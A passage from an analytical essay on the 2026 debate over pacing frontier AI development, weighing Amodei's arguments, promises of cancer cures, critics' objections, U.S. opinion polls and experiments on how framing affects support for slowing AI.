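Other parts of the plan are harder to explain this way. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want one federal law to replace stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. The waiting period would also fall mainly on the companies with the most capable models, including his own.

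Sacks's two objections suggest different remedies. If the danger is that companies will write rules for their own benefit, Congress can write better ones, perhaps with government-funded evaluators. His other objection suggests that companies should slow down voluntarily, but that requires the public to trust the same executives whose motives he doubts.

### Cures as a reason to slow down and a reason not to stop

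Amodei's two essays on slowing AI both begin with its benefits. In the first, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, much as he did in "Machines of Loving Grace". He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. The second essay begins with his early career as a biologist. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also cites new treatments near the beginning, as one reason it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

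Some people who wanted AI to slow down disliked these openings. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the July letter's first sentence, which said AI "could help create a dramatically better future". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, nobody would expect them to begin by praising the better commutes. Mowshowitz thought Soares was too harsh about the letter, but was also frustrated that Amodei felt obliged to start with AI's great potential.

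The promise of benefit probably won the letter some signatures, though. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy signed it and then reassured followers who wanted faster progress: "I stand with you on the side of eliminating death and disease." In the same post, viemccoy promised to fight against a permanent pause. Someone with those views would have found it harder to sign a statement that mentioned only the dangers.

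Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, went further and presented pacing as a way to speed up progress, with the motto "smooth AI is fast AI". The American rush to order large reactors offers some support, because it led to expensive rebuilding. But that example shows only that rushing can slow progress, and software is usually much cheaper to correct than pipes and concrete.

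Amodei also cites these benefits in his case against a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." His other two reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that he believes companies can build it safely. If a pause and a slower pace both make a cancer drug arrive a year later, patients lose the same amount either way. The promise of cures is therefore a reason to keep any delay short, but not a reason to prefer pacing to a pause that causes the same delay. His case has to rest on the other two reasons, which are where Lifland mostly disagrees with him.

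The proposed waiting period would stop a company from using its new model to improve future models, but it would help protect the benefits by still allowing a much wider range of uses, such as studying proteins and reading scans. The two kinds of work would be hard to tell apart, because a program that makes computer chips run more efficiently helps a biologist and an AI researcher equally. Amodei himself describes AI's role in improving AI as a broad spectrum, from routine coding to models that build their successors unaided.

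### "Relics of the past"

Three weeks before his second essay, Amodei was also promising cures to investors. Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November with an investor video. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He connected this to caution, arguing that a company that got the risks right would earn society's permission to operate.

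Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years was impossible. Other doctors and a biotechnology executive also objected. The Information ran an article headlined *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. The cancer specialists in *Will AI cure cancer?* (Longworth, 2026) were more hopeful. They discussed what AI could do for early detection, drug discovery and personalized treatment, as well as the obstacles to getting new inventions to patients.

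There are good reasons to side with the doctors about the date. Amodei allows seven to eight years for testing and approval, so a drug would have to start testing by about 2029 to reach patients by November 2036, unless regulators adopt the faster methods he recommends. Cancer is also many diseases, so one drug would not be enough. Even a perfect remedy takes time to reach everybody. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of the disease was in 1977.

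AI could still do a lot against cancer. A much better treatment for several common types within ten years would be a huge achievement, but it would fall far short of what the video promised and would be a weaker reason to hurry.

Amodei seems to know that the promise has lost some of its force. In August he remarked that talk of curing cancer now sounds like a cliché, but he repeated the promise in September and to investors in November. Both he and the investors had a clear interest in it, which is a reason for caution about the prediction, although he had been making it for two years before the share sale.

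Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who works on health, wrote in a June essay that she would prefer slower AI despite her own risk of cancer. By Bostrom's reasoning, people with more to gain from new medicine should generally accept more danger to get it sooner. But such people might still prefer slower AI, as Pierson does, because carelessly developed AI would also endanger them and others they may care about. Pierson is one person, and an expert, so her view is weak evidence of what most patients want.

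### What the public thinks

For a broader view, the table gives four polls of adults in the United States, from Pew, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute. Pew published the first in 2025 but asked the question in 2024.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 | Are you more worried that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough 58%; too far 21% |
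| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Should government keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | Keep the rules 80%; speed 9% |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | Concerned 50%; excited 10%; equally both 38% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | Should companies develop superhuman AI, and if so when? | Not until proven safe, or never 64%; fast and without regulation 5% |

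The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a slowdown, so its result needs some support from elsewhere, which a Gallup survey provides. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, a critic of the pause proposed in 2023, founded to keep America ahead in technology. Any influence the sponsor had on the questions would probably have favoured speed, yet only 9% of respondents chose it.

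More recent polls have found similar views. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC headlined one of its surveys *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. But 77% were also worried about the price of electricity, so many of them may object to their bills more than to AI. Others may want data centres built elsewhere without wanting AI progress to slow.

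Poll results also depend heavily on wording. Gallup made people choose between rules and speed, which is better than asking only whether they like rules, but it did not mention what they might lose if development slowed. Telling respondents that a delay might postpone new cancer treatments would have been fairer to Andreessen and made the choice harder. In Pew's 2025 survey, about two-thirds of people thought AI should play at least a small part in developing medicines, a view someone can hold while still wanting AI to slow down.

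A large majority in Gallup's survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so the survey doesn't show that Americans are indifferent to China. People may want both safety and the lead, and asking about them separately won't show which they would give up.

### Experiments with messages

Researchers can test the effect of a promise more directly by randomly assigning people different messages and comparing their answers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this with 10,800 people in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Some read headlines about catastrophe, others about present harms, and others about AI's benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The study was about which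 risks concerned people, not how fast they wanted AI to develop.

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI race (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, 2019). One group read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, and another read about the dangers of an arms race. People who read about the dangers agreed more strongly with cooperating with China than with spending more on military AI. In the other groups, including the nationalist one, people supported both policies about equally. The experiment dealt with military AI and took place well before most people had used a chatbot.

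A more useful experiment would tell some participants about possible cures, some about China, some about both and some about neither, then ask them all whether AI should slow down. It could also vary the size of the promised benefit and the length of the delay. A sharp fall in support for slowing down among those who read about cures would be good evidence that such promises weaken restraint. If support hardly changed, Amodei's openings might matter mostly to investors and colleagues.

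Even then, an experiment with the public would not show how politicians respond. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy for *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Stories engaged the legislators about as well as expert information did, which helps to explain why advocates talk about cured patients or a victorious China. But opening an email or clicking on a link is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote.

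Polls are also a poor measure of how much respondents care about an issue. Someone can agree, with little thought, that AI is moving too fast and then vote based on food prices. A smaller group that cares intensely, such as an industry with lobbyists or a town next to a planned data centre, may have more influence than a mildly worried majority. Democrats did well in the November 2026 midterm elections, but we cannot infer from this what voters wanted them to do about AI.

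A politician who agrees with the majority may also distrust the people asking for rules. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI industry leaders as a political liability. And a bill has to settle questions that none of these polls covered, such as who can order a company to stop training, for how long, and whether the rule still applies if China does not adopt it.
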